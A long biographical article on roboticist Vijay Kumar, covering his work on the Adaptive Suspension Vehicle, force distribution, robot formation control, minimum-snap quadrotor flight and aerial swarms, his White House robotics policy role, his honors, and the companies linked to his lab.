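# The career of Vijay Kumar, roboticist and dean of Penn Engineering

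## Education and first decade at Penn, to 1997

Vijay Kumar is a roboticist known mainly for his work on teams of robots and on small flying machines. He has been dean of Penn Engineering, the University of Pennsylvania's School of Engineering and Applied Science, since July 2015. He began his career working on a three-ton robotic vehicle that walked on six legs.

Kumar earned a Bachelor of Technology in mechanical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur in 1983, according to IIT Kanpur's alumni page *Prof. Vijay Kumar*. He explained why he chose engineering in an interview with The Daily Pennsylvanian, Penn's student newspaper, during his first months as dean. He loved science fiction as a teenager, and he quoted Arthur C. Clarke's line that a sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic. Kumar argued that anyone who wants to study magic should learn engineering,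 because no other field is so much about building things that have never existed. He went to the United States at the urging of a mentor who had studied there and who told him that both the culture and the academic opportunities would change him. He was a new dean telling students about events some thirty years earlier, so his account is probably tidier than what happened. He earned a master's degree at Ohio State University and stayed for a doctorate, which he finished in 1987.

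### The Adaptive Suspension Vehicle

At Ohio State, Kumar joined the project to build the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle, a hydraulic six-legged walking machine. According to Ohio State University Libraries, which keeps the project's press clippings, the electrical engineer Robert McGhee and the mechanical engineer Kenneth Waldron led a team of about 60 students and technical assistants. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work under a contract. *An Experimental Study of an Ultra-Mobile Vehicle for Off-Road Transportation* (McGhee and Waldron, 1984) dates that contract to October 1981.

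Waldron and McGhee (1986) wrote in *The adaptive suspension vehicle* that the machine was meant to show that legs could replace wheels or tracks for transport over very rough ground. Legs need only scattered footholds, whereas wheels need a continuous strip of ground that will support them. The designers intended the vehicle to carry industrial and military cargo over mountains, ice and mud, and archivists at Ohio State say it could cross a nine-foot ditch or a seven-foot wall.

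Each of the six legs could lift, reach forward or back, and swing in or out, for a total of 18 powered joints. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Suspension Vehicle*, by Stuart, Aust and colleagues, gives the weight as 3.2 tonnes, which agrees with Kumar's recollection decades later of close to 7,000 pounds. A 900-cc Kawasaki engine drove hydraulic pumps in the legs. The operator sat in a cab at the front, steered with one joystick, and in the more automatic modes did not have to think about where to place the feet.

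Computers did that job, and accounts differ on how many there were. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Vijay Kumar*, a 2019 interview, Kumar described a computer for each of 18 joints and a 19th to coordinate them. Kwak and McGhee (1988), in *Rule-Based Motion Coordination for the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle*, counted 17: fifteen standard single-board computers and two special-purpose ones. Ohio State's archivists give 16. Bihari, Walliser and Patterson (1989), in *Controlling the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle*, described a machine with eight newer processors. The team evidently changed the hardware over time, and Kumar may be remembering an early arrangement or simplifying. For the machine as it stood in 1988, Kwak and McGhee's count is the better evidence, since one of them was one of its two chief designers. Kumar added that other people wrote the operating system, which he believes was the first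 for a multiprocessor machine.

Waldron and Klein, in *Multi-Limbed Locomotion Systems for Space Construction and Maintenance*, explained how the machine turned joystick commands into steps. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measured the body's motion, and the software compared this with the motion the operator had asked for. It used the difference to calculate the acceleration the body needed, and from that the total force. It then added the machine's weight, divided the result among the legs on the ground, and converted each leg's share into forces for that leg's hydraulic actuators. For a leg in the air, the software controlled position and speed instead of force.

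The vehicle first walked in a public demonstration in October 1986, across a parking lot. Its designers had planned for a top speed of 7.5 kilometers an hour, but it reached only 3.6, and Stuart and colleagues blamed slow onboard computers rather than the mechanics. They tested the machine for forestry by having an operator walk it through a mock plantation of painted pipes, and it brushed against only three of them in three trials. It fared worse in soaked ground, where climbing in and out of a mudhole nearly 0.7 meters deep twisted the frame enough to crack it at the welds. By then DARPA's interest had faded after trouble in cold-weather tests, and no fleet of walking trucks was built.

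### The thesis problem

Waldron advised Kumar's thesis, *Motion Planning for Legged Locomotion Systems on Uneven Terrain*, according to the page *Vijay Kumar* on Academic Tree, a user-edited genealogy of researchers. The papers the two men published together are consistent with this. In the podcast interview, Kumar described the problem as coordinating the legs, and in particular the pressures in the hydraulic cylinders, so that the machine walked efficiently. This is difficult because the laws of mechanics do not determine how hard each leg should push.

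A count shows why. In its usual gait the vehicle stood on three feet, two on one side and one on the other, while the remaining three swung forward. Each foot on the ground can push in three directions: up, along the vehicle and across it. Treat the foot as a point that transmits force but no twist, which is the simplification at the center of Kumar and Waldron (1988), in *Force Distribution in Closed Kinematic Chains*. Three feet then have nine unknown force components. Write **f**₁, **f**₂ and **f**₃ for the three forces and **r**₁, **r**₂ and **r**₃ for the positions of the feet. To hold the body up and move it as intended, the feet must together supply a certain total force **F** and a certain total turning moment **M**:

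**f**₁ + **f**₂ + **f**₃ = **F**

**r**₁ × **f**₁ + **r**₂ × **f**₂ + **r**₃ × **f**₃ = **M**

Each line stands for three equations, one per direction in space, so there are six in all. With nine unknowns, the control program can set three quantities freely. With all six feet down, there are eighteen unknowns and still six equations, so it can set twelve.

Each free quantity is the force with which two feet push apart along the line joining them. The two pushes are equal and opposite, so they cancel in both equations and do not move the body. Three feet form three such pairs, one for each free quantity. On level ground these pushes are horizontal, since balance alone fixes how much weight each foot carries. Based on the ground pressures that Stuart and colleagues calculated, the foot that was alone on its side of the body carried about 1.6 tonnes, and the other two carried about 0.8 tonnes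 each.

The choice first affects whether the feet slip. A foot slides when the sideways force on it exceeds the grip that its load provides. With a friction coefficient of one half, a foot under 0.8 tonnes of load holds against a sideways push of up to 0.4 tonnes. If the software makes the two feet on one side press apart harder than that, both slide, even though the forces satisfy all six equations. But when the feet are on the two banks of a ditch, some outward push improves the grip by bringing the force on each foot closer to a right angle with the bank.

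When one leg pushes against another while the body moves, the second leg absorbs work done by the first, and a hydraulic system recovers little of that energy. Waldron and Klein therefore set up their coordination software to keep the legs from loading each other. But in *Minimum energy force distribution for a walking robot*, Jayarajan calculated the foot forces that use the least energy over a whole walking cycle of a six-legged machine, and they followed the same pattern as the sideways pushes some insects use to save muscle force and energy. A sideways push probably helps because it can line the force up with the leg, which reduces the effort at the joints. Keeping the legs from pushing against each other is a sensible default, but a particular leg design may do better without it.

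Kumar and Waldron's paper showed what the most common mathematical shortcut does to this choice. The shortcut, the Moore-Penrose generalized inverse, picks out of all the force sets that balance the one with the smallest sum of squares. For point contacts, every force in that solution has the form

**f**ᵢ = **a** + **b** × **r**ᵢ

where **a** and **b** are the same for all feet. The pattern is the one that velocities follow in a rigid body that turns about an axis while sliding along it, like a screw. Now take any two feet, *i* and *j*. The difference between their forces is **b** × (**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ), which is at right angles to the line between them, and so

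(**f**ⱼ − **f**ᵢ) · (**r**ⱼ − **r**ᵢ) = 0

This means that no pair of feet squeezes together or presses apart. It also reduced the computation needed, which mattered for a machine that walked at half its design speed because it lacked computing power. However many feet are on the ground, **a** and **b** contain only six numbers, and the six balance equations determine them. If the terrain requires extra grip, the program can add pushes between pairs of feet afterwards without upsetting the balance. This was one of the first attempts to define such internal forces, and roboticists have not agreed on a single definition since.

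The same analysis applies to a hand holding an object, with fingertips in place of the feet and the object in place of the vehicle's body. *A comparison of methods for the control of redundantly-actuated robotic systems* groups mechanical hands, legged vehicles and cooperating robot arms together because all of them have more actuators than the task requires, so the balance equations alone cannot determine the forces. The method in *Analysis and visualization of the contact force solution space* finds every set of forces that satisfies both balance and friction for three feet, then chooses one. It also works for planning a grasp.

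Gravity presses a walking machine's foot onto the ground, but only the grip itself presses a fingertip onto a glass. Two fingers that do not squeeze cannot hold the glass up, because there is no friction. A grasp therefore needs the internal force that the walking machine mostly did without. In *Sub-Optimal Algorithms for Force Distribution in Multifingered Grippers*, Kumar and Waldron (1987) computed a grasp in two steps, first finding the forces that balance the object and then adding a squeeze. To make the second step fast, they assumed that the line at right angles to the surface under each fingertip passes through the center of the contact points, so the program does not need to know the object's shape. This assumption is about right for a ball, but on an awkward shape it can point the squeeze in a poor direction, and they discussed the problems this causes. They fairly called the method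 sub-optimal, since it gives up the best grip to find a usable one quickly.

### Penn and the GRASP Laboratory

Kumar joined Penn's mechanical engineering faculty in 1987, straight from his doctorate. The university already had a robotics center, the General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception (GRASP) Laboratory, which the computer scientist Ruzena Bajcsy had founded in 1979. Bajcsy worked on machine perception, or how robots interpret data from cameras and other sensors. Kumar came from the mechanical side of robotics, which deals with linkages, forces and contact. He later directed the laboratory.

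Kumar's early research at Penn continued his work from Ohio State. *Kinematics of Redundantly Actuated Closed Chains* (Kumar and Gardner, 1990) again addressed how to share force, this time among the actuators of a robot arm that combined an ordinary chain of joints with several actuators working in parallel. Such an arm has singularities, positions in which the usual relation between joint motion and hand motion breaks down. Kumar and Gardner gave methods for dividing the force well while avoiding those positions or, where it helped, using them. Kumar was still working on walking machines in April 1996, when he and Chun-Hung Chen presented the conference paper *Motion planning of walking robots in environments with uncertainty* (Chen and Kumar, 1996).

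Kumar's group in the GRASP Laboratory also worked on an all-terrain wheelchair that used legs to climb stairs and get over obstacles, a much smaller project than the DARPA vehicle. *The Lindback and Provost's Awards* (1996), in the university's news journal *Almanac*, mentions a "Walking Wheelchair" among the devices that students developed in his design classes. Later in the decade Kumar turned to teams of robots. He returned to the hand as an illustration, describing a thumb and forefinger controlled by separate computers that have to cooperate to pick up a pen.

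Kumar won early recognition for both research and teaching. In 1991 the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, gave him a Presidential Young Investigator Award, a prize for faculty near the start of their careers. In 1996 he won a Lindback Award for Distinguished Teaching. According to the University of Pennsylvania Archives, Penn had given these awards since 1961, normally eight a year with half in the health schools, and two committees chose the winners from nominations by faculty and students. The prize was worth $3,000, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Ten profs honored with teaching awards* (1996).

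The award citation describes specific achievements, though such citations are never critical. Kumar, then an associate professor, had introduced new robotics courses, modernized the laboratory course for final-year students and created another in mechatronics, which combines mechanical design with electronics and computer control. Some of his undergraduates had published in professional journals. In Almanac, a former student described returning to Kumar's classes every year, partly to understand the subject better and partly to copy his teaching, and usually finding several other graduate students there doing the same.

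In 1997 Kumar received the Ferdinand Freudenstein Award at the Fifth National Conference on Mechanisms and Robotics, and Penn promoted him to full professor ten years after he arrived.

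## Robot teams, flying robots and academic posts, 1998 to 2012

Kumar directed the GRASP Laboratory from 1998 to 2004. He was also deputy dean for research from 2000 to 2004, chaired the department of mechanical engineering and applied mechanics from 2005 to 2008, and was deputy dean for education from 2008 to 2012, when he helped create several master's programs. Penn's Almanac published these dates in 2015, when the university announced his deanship. Some biographies date the GRASP directorship from 2000, perhaps confusing it with the deputy deanship that began that year, but the university's own dates are more reliable. Kumar held an administrative post for nearly all of the years from 1998 to 2012, while his research moved from wheeled ground robots to twenty small aircraft flying in formation.

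### Formation control

Robots that carry a load together or map a building often need to keep a certain geometric arrangement as they move, a problem known as formation control. Planning every robot's motion at once requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of robots and obstacles. In *Modeling and Control of Formations of Nonholonomic Mobile Robots*, Desai, Ostrowski and Kumar (2001) instead planned a path for a single lead robot and gave each of the others a rule for following. Jaydev Desai had developed much of the theory in his doctoral thesis, which he finished under Kumar in 1998. James Ostrowski was a colleague in the GRASP Laboratory.

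They used two rules. A follower keeps either a set distance and bearing to one leader or set distances to two other robots. Each rule fixes two quantities because a wheeled robot has only two controls, forward speed and turning rate. Like a car, it cannot slide sideways, which is what "nonholonomic" in the title refers to.

For the first rule, let *l* be the distance from the leader to a point on the follower that lies a short way *d* ahead of its axle, and let ψ be the bearing of that point as seen from the leader. The leader moves at speed *v*₁ and turns at rate ω₁, and the follower at *v*₂ and ω₂. Then

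d*l*/d*t* = *v*₂ cos γ − *v*₁ cos ψ + *d* ω₂ sin γ

dψ/d*t* = (*v*₁ sin ψ − *v*₂ sin γ + *d* ω₂ cos γ − *l* ω₁) / *l*

where γ is ψ plus the difference between the two robots' headings. The control program decides how fast the distance and the bearing should return to their set values, puts those rates on the left, and solves for the follower's speed and turning rate. The small offset *d* is essential. Without it ω₂ would drop out of both equations, leaving one control for two quantities.

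A follower also has to measure its leader's speed and turning rate or receive them by radio, because the equations include them along with distance, bearing and relative heading. Suppose a robot drives straight behind a leader moving at half a meter per second, and adds one meter per second of speed for every meter that the gap is too long. If the robot has the leader's speed, it matches that speed and closes the gap. Without it, the robot moves only when the gap is too long, so it settles half a meter too far back. In a line of five such robots, each follower adds its own half meter, and the last one trails two meters behind its proper place.

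Even with good speed measurements, errors can pass down the line because each robot reacts to its leader's corrections as well as to the intended path. Highway engineers had studied the same effect in columns of automated cars. Desai and his coauthors acknowledged that it was important but focused instead on how a team changes shape. They modeled the team as a graph that records who follows whom. If every robot follows one or two robots with lower numbers than its own, there are three possible arrangements for three robots and 2,700 for six. They listed the ways a robot can switch between arrangements but did not determine how to choose the best one. They tested the theory in simulations with random sensor noise. In one, three robots changed from a triangle to a line, and in another, six changed from a triangle to a rectangle while avoiding obstacles.

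A year later, in *A Vision-Based Formation Control Framework*, Das, Fierro and colleagues (2002) ran formations of three real car-like robots without any global positioning system. Each robot's only external sensor was a camera that saw in all directions. A robot that could see two others kept a set distance from both. If it could see only one, it kept a set distance and bearing from that robot, and if it could see neither, it navigated alone. Keeping two distances lowers the risk of collision because it controls every gap directly, but this rule fails when the three robots are in a straight line. To avoid an obstacle, a follower treated the obstacle's nearest point as another robot and kept a set distance from it.

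Kumar also coauthored this paper, which dealt with the chain problem more directly. Das and his coauthors proved that a two-robot formation is stable if the leader keeps moving forward without turning too sharply and the follower does not start out facing the wrong way. They had no general proof for larger teams. They found that shape errors tend to grow with the number of links between the lead robot and a follower, so they recommended the arrangement with the shortest chains. *Leader-to-Formation Stability* (Tanner, Pappas and Kumar, 2004) replaced this rule of thumb with estimates of how much a given arrangement amplifies the leader's disturbances. Designers can use these estimates to calculate safety bounds. George Pappas, a control theorist, and Herbert Tanner were Kumar's main partners in this more mathematical part of the work.

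### Flying with four rotors

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Kumar said that his group's ground formations had been less impressive and less beautiful than the three-dimensional ones his students flew in 2011. The ground formations were also easier, because a wheeled robot can stop when something goes wrong, while a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, has to stay in the air.

A quadrotor has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, but its control program can set only four quantities, the total thrust and the turning moments about three axes. The thrust always points out of the top of the aircraft, so it must tilt to move sideways. Most control methods of the time assumed that the tilt stayed small. In *Minimum Snap Trajectory Generation and Control for Quadrotors* (2011), Daniel Mellinger and Kumar wanted flights through narrow openings at steep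 angles. Mellinger, then a student in Kumar's laboratory, worked on most of its flying experiments in this period.

Their planner chooses just four quantities over time, the three coordinates of position and the heading. Everything else follows from these. If the planned acceleration is **a**, the rotors must supply the force

**T** = *m*(**a** + *g***z**)

where *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration of gravity and **z** a unit vector pointing up. The length of **T** is the total thrust, and its direction is where the top of the aircraft must point. To accelerate sideways at 1 *g* without losing height, for example, a quadrotor tilts 45 degrees and produces 1.41 times its hovering thrust. The heading then settles how far the body has rotated about the thrust direction. This breaks down when the aircraft pitches a full 90 degrees, because the heading no longer determines the orientation there.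 Near that attitude the software compares two possible orientations and takes the one closer to the actual one.

How fast the body must rotate depends on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes and the third derivative of position. How fast that rotation must speed up or slow down depends on snap, the fourth derivative. The rotors change the rotation by applying turning moments, so an abrupt change in snap requires an abrupt change from the motors. Mellinger and Kumar therefore looked for the path with the smallest total squared snap. For heading, they minimized the second derivative because the corresponding moment depends on it.

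The simplest case is a straight move of 2 meters from rest to rest, with acceleration and jerk also zero at both ends. That makes eight conditions, four at each end, and they fix the eight coefficients of a seventh-degree polynomial (four of them turn out to be zero):

*x*(*s*) = 2(35*s*⁴ − 84*s*⁵ + 70*s*⁶ − 20*s*⁷)

Here *s* is the fraction of the flight time that has passed. After a quarter of the time, the aircraft has covered only about 0.14 meters, compared with 0.5 meters at constant speed. Halfway through the flight time, it is at the midpoint of its path and moving at about 2.2 times its average speed. It then slows down as gently as it sped up.

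The same curve works for any flight time. If the move takes two seconds in level flight, and air drag is ignored, the aircraft tilts by at most about 21 degrees, first forward and then backward to brake. If the move takes one second, the accelerations are four times as large and the tilt reaches about 57 degrees. An operator can therefore make a plan safer by slowing it down, without calculating a new path. For a longer route, the planner joins several polynomials, one for each stretch between waypoints, and can confine the aircraft to a corridor of a given width. It can also shift time from one stretch to another to lower the total snap.

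In one experiment, somebody threw a hoop into the air and a quadrotor flew through it. The software predicted where the hoop would fall, then rescaled a precomputed path to end at that point, which is quicker than computing a new one. The flight took 0.9 seconds. Even for the most distant interception point, the aircraft stayed within 8 centimeters of its planned path in every direction, although it reached 3.6 meters per second and pitched up to 60 degrees. In another experiment, it flew repeatedly through three fixed hoops, first at eight seconds a lap and then, less accurately, at four.

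These figures measure how well the quadrotor followed a path when its position was already known. A motion-capture system, which uses fixed cameras to track markers on a moving object, supplied its position, orientation and velocity. Onboard sensors measured only its rate of rotation.

For still more abrupt maneuvers, Mellinger, Michael and Kumar (2012), in *Trajectory Generation and Control for Precise Aggressive Maneuvers with Quadrotors*, split each maneuver into segments and corrected the controller for each segment over repeated trials. The minimum-snap method spread more widely because it starts from a list of waypoints and requires no trial runs. *Polynomial Trajectory Planning for Aggressive Indoor Quadrotor Flight* (2013), from MIT, extended that method with a reformulation that keeps the calculation numerically stable.

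### Teams in the air

*Experimental Evaluation of Multirobot Aerial Control Algorithms* (Michael, Mellinger and colleagues, 2010) describes the indoor testbed used for the team experiments. Its lead author, Nathan Michael, was also second author on the paper on aggressive maneuvers. The testbed used motion capture to track all the aircraft, and researchers could test software beforehand in a simulator that imitated the real aircraft's time delays.

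A small quadrotor can lift very little, so the group had several carry one object. Mellinger, Shomin and colleagues (2010), in *Cooperative Grasping and Transport using Multiple Quadrotors*, fixed four aircraft of about 500 grams each to wooden frames weighing more than 1.2 kilograms. This raised the same problem as Kumar's thesis on leg coordination. Four quadrotors produce sixteen forces and moments, but only four totals matter for the frame, its lift and three turning moments, so twelve quantities are free. The solution was again a Moore-Penrose inverse, this time with weights. Mellinger and his coauthors penalized twisting more than lifting, because the Velcro attachments resisted a pull better than a twist. To tilt the frame, the aircraft on one side therefore mostly pushed harder, and each aircraft twisted less. For plain lift, all four shared the load equally.

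The four aircraft carried a cross-shaped frame around a tilted circle with a radius of 0.8 meters at 0.6 meters per second. They held position less precisely than one quadrotor does alone, because a wide frame is slow to turn. In a second trial, two quadrotors with grippers made from fishing hooks landed on a 320-gram structure, gripped it, flew it twice around the same circle and returned it to its starting place. In the experiments, cameras measured the positions 100 times a second, a computer on the ground calculated the commands, and a radio link sent them to the aircraft. Each aircraft could in principle have calculated its own commands from its own sensors.

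Quentin Lindsey, a graduate student, used quadrotors for construction. Their acrylic grippers had a layer of foam to help hold the parts. In *Construction with quadrotor teams*, Lindsey, Mellinger and Kumar (2012) had quadrotors assemble towers from beams and connectors that snapped together with magnets. A user supplied a blueprint, and the software worked out the order of assembly. It completed one square at a time, because air from the rotors could knock down a beam supported at only one end. That order cannot produce a layer with a hole in it, since the last beam would have to fit between two connectors already in place. Lindsey's second procedure handles holes, but it leaves more beams supported at only one end, which increases the risk of beams falling.

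With Matthew Turpin, Kumar extended the formation work to quadrotors. *Trajectory Design and Control for Aggressive Formation Flight with Quadrotors* (Turpin, Michael and Kumar, 2012) again specified a formation by separations and bearings, but each aircraft now planned its own path from the information it had received about the others' plans and positions. The quadrotors kept acceptable formation as their motions became more aggressive and communication got worse.

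The largest demonstration used a team of 20 smaller aircraft, each weighing 73 grams and measuring 21 centimeters across. *Towards A Swarm of Agile Micro Quadrotors* (Kushleyev, Kumar and Mellinger, 2012) described the aircraft and their flight as a team. Alex Kushleyev and Mellinger had built the aircraft, which could flip over completely in 0.4 seconds. Small size makes tight formations practical because a smaller aircraft can change its rotation more quickly. Its resistance to rotation falls with the fifth power of its radius, while the turning moment falls only with the fourth power if thrust shrinks in step with weight, so an aircraft of half the size can change its rotation twice as fast.

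The 20 aircraft flew in groups through three-dimensional surroundings whose layout was known to the planner in advance. They estimated their own tilt on board, but an external system again supplied their positions. Strictly speaking, a robot swarm acts mostly on local information, so this was a swarm in numbers and coordination but not yet in sensing.

### The TED talk

In February 2012 Kumar presented this work at TED in a talk titled *Robots that fly ... and cooperate* (Kumar, 2012). He explained minimum snap to a general audience and showed videos of the robots flying through hoops, carrying loads together, building structures and flying in 20-robot formations, in which they passed within inches of each other.

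He modeled the teams on desert ants. A group of ants can carry a piece of fig home without a coordinator or explicit communication because each ant senses its neighbors and the load. From this Kumar drew three requirements for robots: no central control, reliance on local information, and no dependence on which particular robots are nearby. The robots in the videos did not fully meet these requirements. Their main limitation, which he acknowledged to the audience, was that every demonstration up to that point had depended on motion capture. In the 2019 podcast interview, he pointed out a more basic difference between robots and ants. Robots need some information that ants do without, because people usually give them tasks in a global frame of reference, such as surrounding a particular building.

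Kumar then described a quadrotor that carried its own camera and laser scanner, so it could fly without the cameras in the laboratory. Shaojie Shen, whom Kumar introduced as Frank, had worked on it with Michael. It entered a building for the first time, built a map from features such as doorways and furniture, and estimated its position within that map 100 times a second. Shen was steering it remotely in the clip, but Kumar said it could also choose its own route by heading for the places it had the least information about. The talk did not show a team of robots flying this way.

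The talk ended with a video of nine quadrotors playing the James Bond theme on six instruments. Kushleyev and Mellinger had made the video in three days. *Flying robots swoop and swarm as a team* (2012), a news report from the following weekend, reported more than 200,000 online views of the talk by the end of the conference. TED's page later showed about 5.4 million.

Members of the group behind the videos soon began to leave Penn. GRASP Lab's *10 Innovators Who Changed the World in 2013* (2013), which reported a magazine award for the swarm work, listed Michael at Carnegie Mellon University, and Mellinger and Kushleyev at their company, KMel Robotics. Shen and Turpin were still at Penn. Large indoor teams commonly used motion capture for years afterwards. *Crazyswarm*, which reported a larger indoor swarm than Penn's in 2017, used it too. Kumar's laboratory later built a swarm without it.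 Weinstein, Cho and colleagues described how the quadrotors in that swarm worked out their motion from onboard cameras and inertial sensors.

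## White House service, honors and companies

In 2012 Kumar took leave from Penn to become assistant director for robotics and cyber-physical systems at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Cyber-physical systems are physical equipment that networked computers sense and control, such as traffic lights, power grids and hospital monitors. OSTP advises the US president and coordinates research policy across the federal government. It has no large grant programs of its own, so its staff depend on persuading the agencies that do.

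Sources differ by a year on when Kumar left OSTP. *Vijay Kumar Named Dean of Penn Engineering*, from the Mack Institute, a research center at Penn's business school, lists his leave from Penn as 2012 to 2014. His biography at the Penn Institute for Urban Research lists his time at OSTP as 2012 to 2013. He was still there on December 12, 2013, when he spoke for the office at the White House launch of the SmartAmerica Challenge. By the time the program's teams showed their results in 2014, another roboticist, Richard Voyles, had the same title. Kumar probably left OSTP around the end of 2013 and stayed on leave from Penn into 2014, which would make both sets of dates right.

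### Robotics policy

President Obama announced the National Robotics Initiative in June 2011, the year before Kumar arrived at the White House. The initiative was meant to develop robots that work with people and extend what people can do. Most factory robots at the time worked behind fences, because a strong arm following a fixed program will hit anyone who steps into its path.

*The Road to Cutting-Edge Robots*, by Kumar and Tom Kalil, then OSTP's deputy director for technology and innovation, described how the initiative became a research program. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the Department of Agriculture set up the program jointly in 2012. They invited proposals for more than $50 million of research on robots that could operate safely close to people. By the program's second year, nine funding agencies had joined the team behind it, along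 with national laboratories such as those of the Army and the Navy. Kalil and Kumar wanted robots to help astronauts on dangerous missions, assist in medical procedures, watch crops for disease and make factory workers safer and more productive, uses that match the funders' interests fairly closely.

Kalil and Kumar wrote their post to mark the release of a new national robotics roadmap in March 2013, an update to one from 2009. They expected the roadmap to help the initiative take on a wider range of applications, and they thanked partners in industry, universities and government for their work. Kumar's documented role was to present the roadmap for the administration and connect it to a program that was already spending money. He was also a professor on loan from his university, promoting a program that funds laboratories like his own. OSTP often borrows university specialists, who know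 their field well but are seldom neutral about how much money it should get.

In August 2013 he and Kalil moderated a public video discussion on robots, with the novelist John Green choosing questions for a panel of researchers. Larson, another OSTP adviser, promoted the event in *We the Geeks*, forecasting that innovations the initiative was speeding up could add over $100 billion to the American economy within a decade. Larson did not explain the basis for this figure, which is about 2,000 times the size of the 2012 solicitation, and it is best read as publicity.

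The SmartAmerica Challenge was part of the other half of Kumar's job. Geoff Mulligan and Sokwoo Rhee created it while they were Presidential Innovation Fellows, outside technologists who join the government for a limited term. They wanted to connect cyber-physical systems from different industries, such as medical devices and emergency services, and show that doing so had practical benefits. According to SmartAmerica, more than 65 companies, universities and agencies came to the launch and formed 12 teams working on health care, transportation, energy and disaster response. Kumar and Patrick Gallagher, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, told the teams that if they built something amazing, the government would "shine a national spotlight" on it.

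The government kept that promise after Kumar had left. Voyles's *SmartAmerica Challenge* describes a White House event where selected teams demonstrated their projects, followed the next day by an exhibition at the Washington convention center. By then there were at least 24 teams, drawn from more than 100 organizations. In all three activities, Kumar publicly advocated for work that others had started or led. He may have had more influence in meetings between agencies, which leave little public record.

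### Honors

The National Academy of Engineering elected Kumar in February 2013, while he was at the White House. The academy is a private nonprofit that advises the federal government on engineering, and its members elect the new ones. That year they elected 69 members and 11 foreign associates (Sigma Xi, 2013). Three of them were Penn engineers, according to GRASP Lab's *Dr. Vijay Kumar elected to the National Academy of Engineering* (2013).

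The academy's citation credited Kumar with contributions to cooperative robotics, networked vehicles and unmanned aircraft, and with leadership in robotics research and education. Five years later, the Robotics and Automation Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave him its Pioneer Award. GRASP Lab's *2018 RAS Pioneer Award* (2018) describes the prize as one for people in mid or late career who opened new areas of research. The award's citation again named cooperative robotics and networked aerial vehicles. Neither citation mentions the minimum-snap method for single quadrotors. Citations are too short to cover a career, but these two suggest that his peers most valued his work on robot teams.

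In 2014, Kumar received the Engelberger Robotics Award from the robot industry's trade association. The award is named after Joseph Engelberger, whose company sold the first industrial robots. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society gave Kumar two awards that recognize work for the profession, the Distinguished Service Award in 2012 and the George Saridis Leadership Award in 2017. His service included being chief editor of the *Journal of Mechanisms and Robotics*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 2020 he received the IEEE Robotics and Automation Award, an award from the whole institute rather than one of its societies.

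These dates come from the Engineering Research Visioning Alliance (ERVA), which proposes directions for engineering research and in which Kumar took part. ERVA also lists eight best-paper awards between 2002 and 2016. These awards are narrower evidence than a career prize, but a conference jury gives them for a particular result, so an author's fame should matter less. Six of the eight date from 2011 or later, when flying robots dominated his laboratory's output.

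Kumar became a fellow of ASME in 2003 and of IEEE in 2005, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society. The American Philosophical Society, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1743, elected him in 2018. Its members come from the humanities and public life as well as the sciences.

Two further memberships are harder to date. Purdue University's *Kumar Named National Academy of Inventors Fellow* announced his election to the academy, which recognizes inventors with US patents. Riseupp's *Pioneering Robotics and Autonomous Systems Leader*, a promotional profile, adds membership in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Neither gives a year. ERVA's biography, in which the latest award is from 2020, omits both memberships, so they may date from 2021 or later, though short biographies often leave things out.

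### Companies and the Y-Prize

Alex Kushleyev and Daniel Mellinger, who had built Penn's swarm of small quadrotors, founded KMel Robotics in late 2011. Kumar had taught and worked with them, but it was not his company. KMel designed multi-rotor aircraft and became known for choreographed flight, according to Xconomy's *Qualcomm Buys Aerial Drone Startup with Advanced Control Technology*. The company made a television advertisement for Lexus in 2013 and a dance by up to eight quadrotors for a trade show in 2014. In another video, six-rotor aircraft played Christmas carols.

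In December 2014, DARPA announced that it wanted KMel to supply drones no more than 28 inches wide that could fly through cluttered indoor spaces at 20 meters per second or more. This was a harder task than the thrown-hoop flight at Penn, because the drones would have to fly more than five times as fast and find their own way.

Qualcomm, the maker of mobile phone chips, bought KMel on February 2, 2015, after KMel had spent a little over three years as an independent company. Neither company disclosed the price. Qualcomm already had ties to the GRASP Laboratory, and the two had shown a smartphone-controlled drone at that year's Consumer Electronics Show, according to Technical.ly's *Dancing drone maker KMel Robotics gets acquired by Qualcomm*. Kushleyev and Mellinger became Qualcomm engineers in Philadelphia. Fisher (2015) reported in *Qualcomm acquires KMel Robotics* that they replaced the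 catalog of projects on KMel's website with a short notice of the sale.

Meanwhile, Kumar was asking students how else the flying robots might be used. In early 2012 he took the idea of a contest to Mark Yim, another Penn roboticist, who knew that the management professor David Hsu was already running something similar in his entrepreneurship class. Hsu's students tried the idea with Kumar's quadrotors, and that fall the three professors turned it into a campus-wide competition, the Y-Prize. Its founders call it an inverted X-Prize, according to the Y-Prize's published history. Y-Prize teams receive a technology developed at Penn and look for a problem it could solve, whereas X-Prize teams are given a problem and must find a technology to solve it.

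The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Wharton and Engineering School collaborate on Y-Prize* (2012) credited the idea to Kumar and Hsu, and GlobeNewswire's *Fourth Annual University of Pennsylvania 10K Y Prize Competition Grand Prize Winner* (2016) named the same two as founders. Yim's role was evidently to introduce them. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Pimp My Robot*, early winners could also get a non-exclusive license to the Penn patents and other rights they needed. Such a license lets a team start a business without first negotiating for the technology, but Penn can license the same rights to competitors. The contest was still running in 2026, when five first-year students won $15,000 for proposing to use 3D-printed concrete that absorbs carbon to deal with abandoned oil and gas wells (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026).

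Kumar's own company, Exyn Technologies, dates from 2014. GRASP Lab's *Exyn Technologies, Inc* describes it as a way to commercialize his research on small flying robots, and as the first joint venture between Penn and IP Group, an investor in university research. Exyn Technologies' *Prospectus 2026* (2026) names only Kumar as founder. Most other accounts also name Nader Elm, who had worked in the GRASP Laboratory and ran the company until 2023.

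Exyn sells software that lets a drone or ground robot explore a place with no satellite positioning, map or radio link. It also sells a sensor unit, the Nexys, that carries the software from one machine to another. The unit's laser scanner measures the distance to about a million points a second. The software matches each scan to earlier ones to work out how far the robot has moved, then adds the new points to a three-dimensional map. In the most widely used mode, the operator marks out an area and the robot surveys it alone. Kumar's TED talk included an early version of the same idea, a quadrotor with its own laser scanner.

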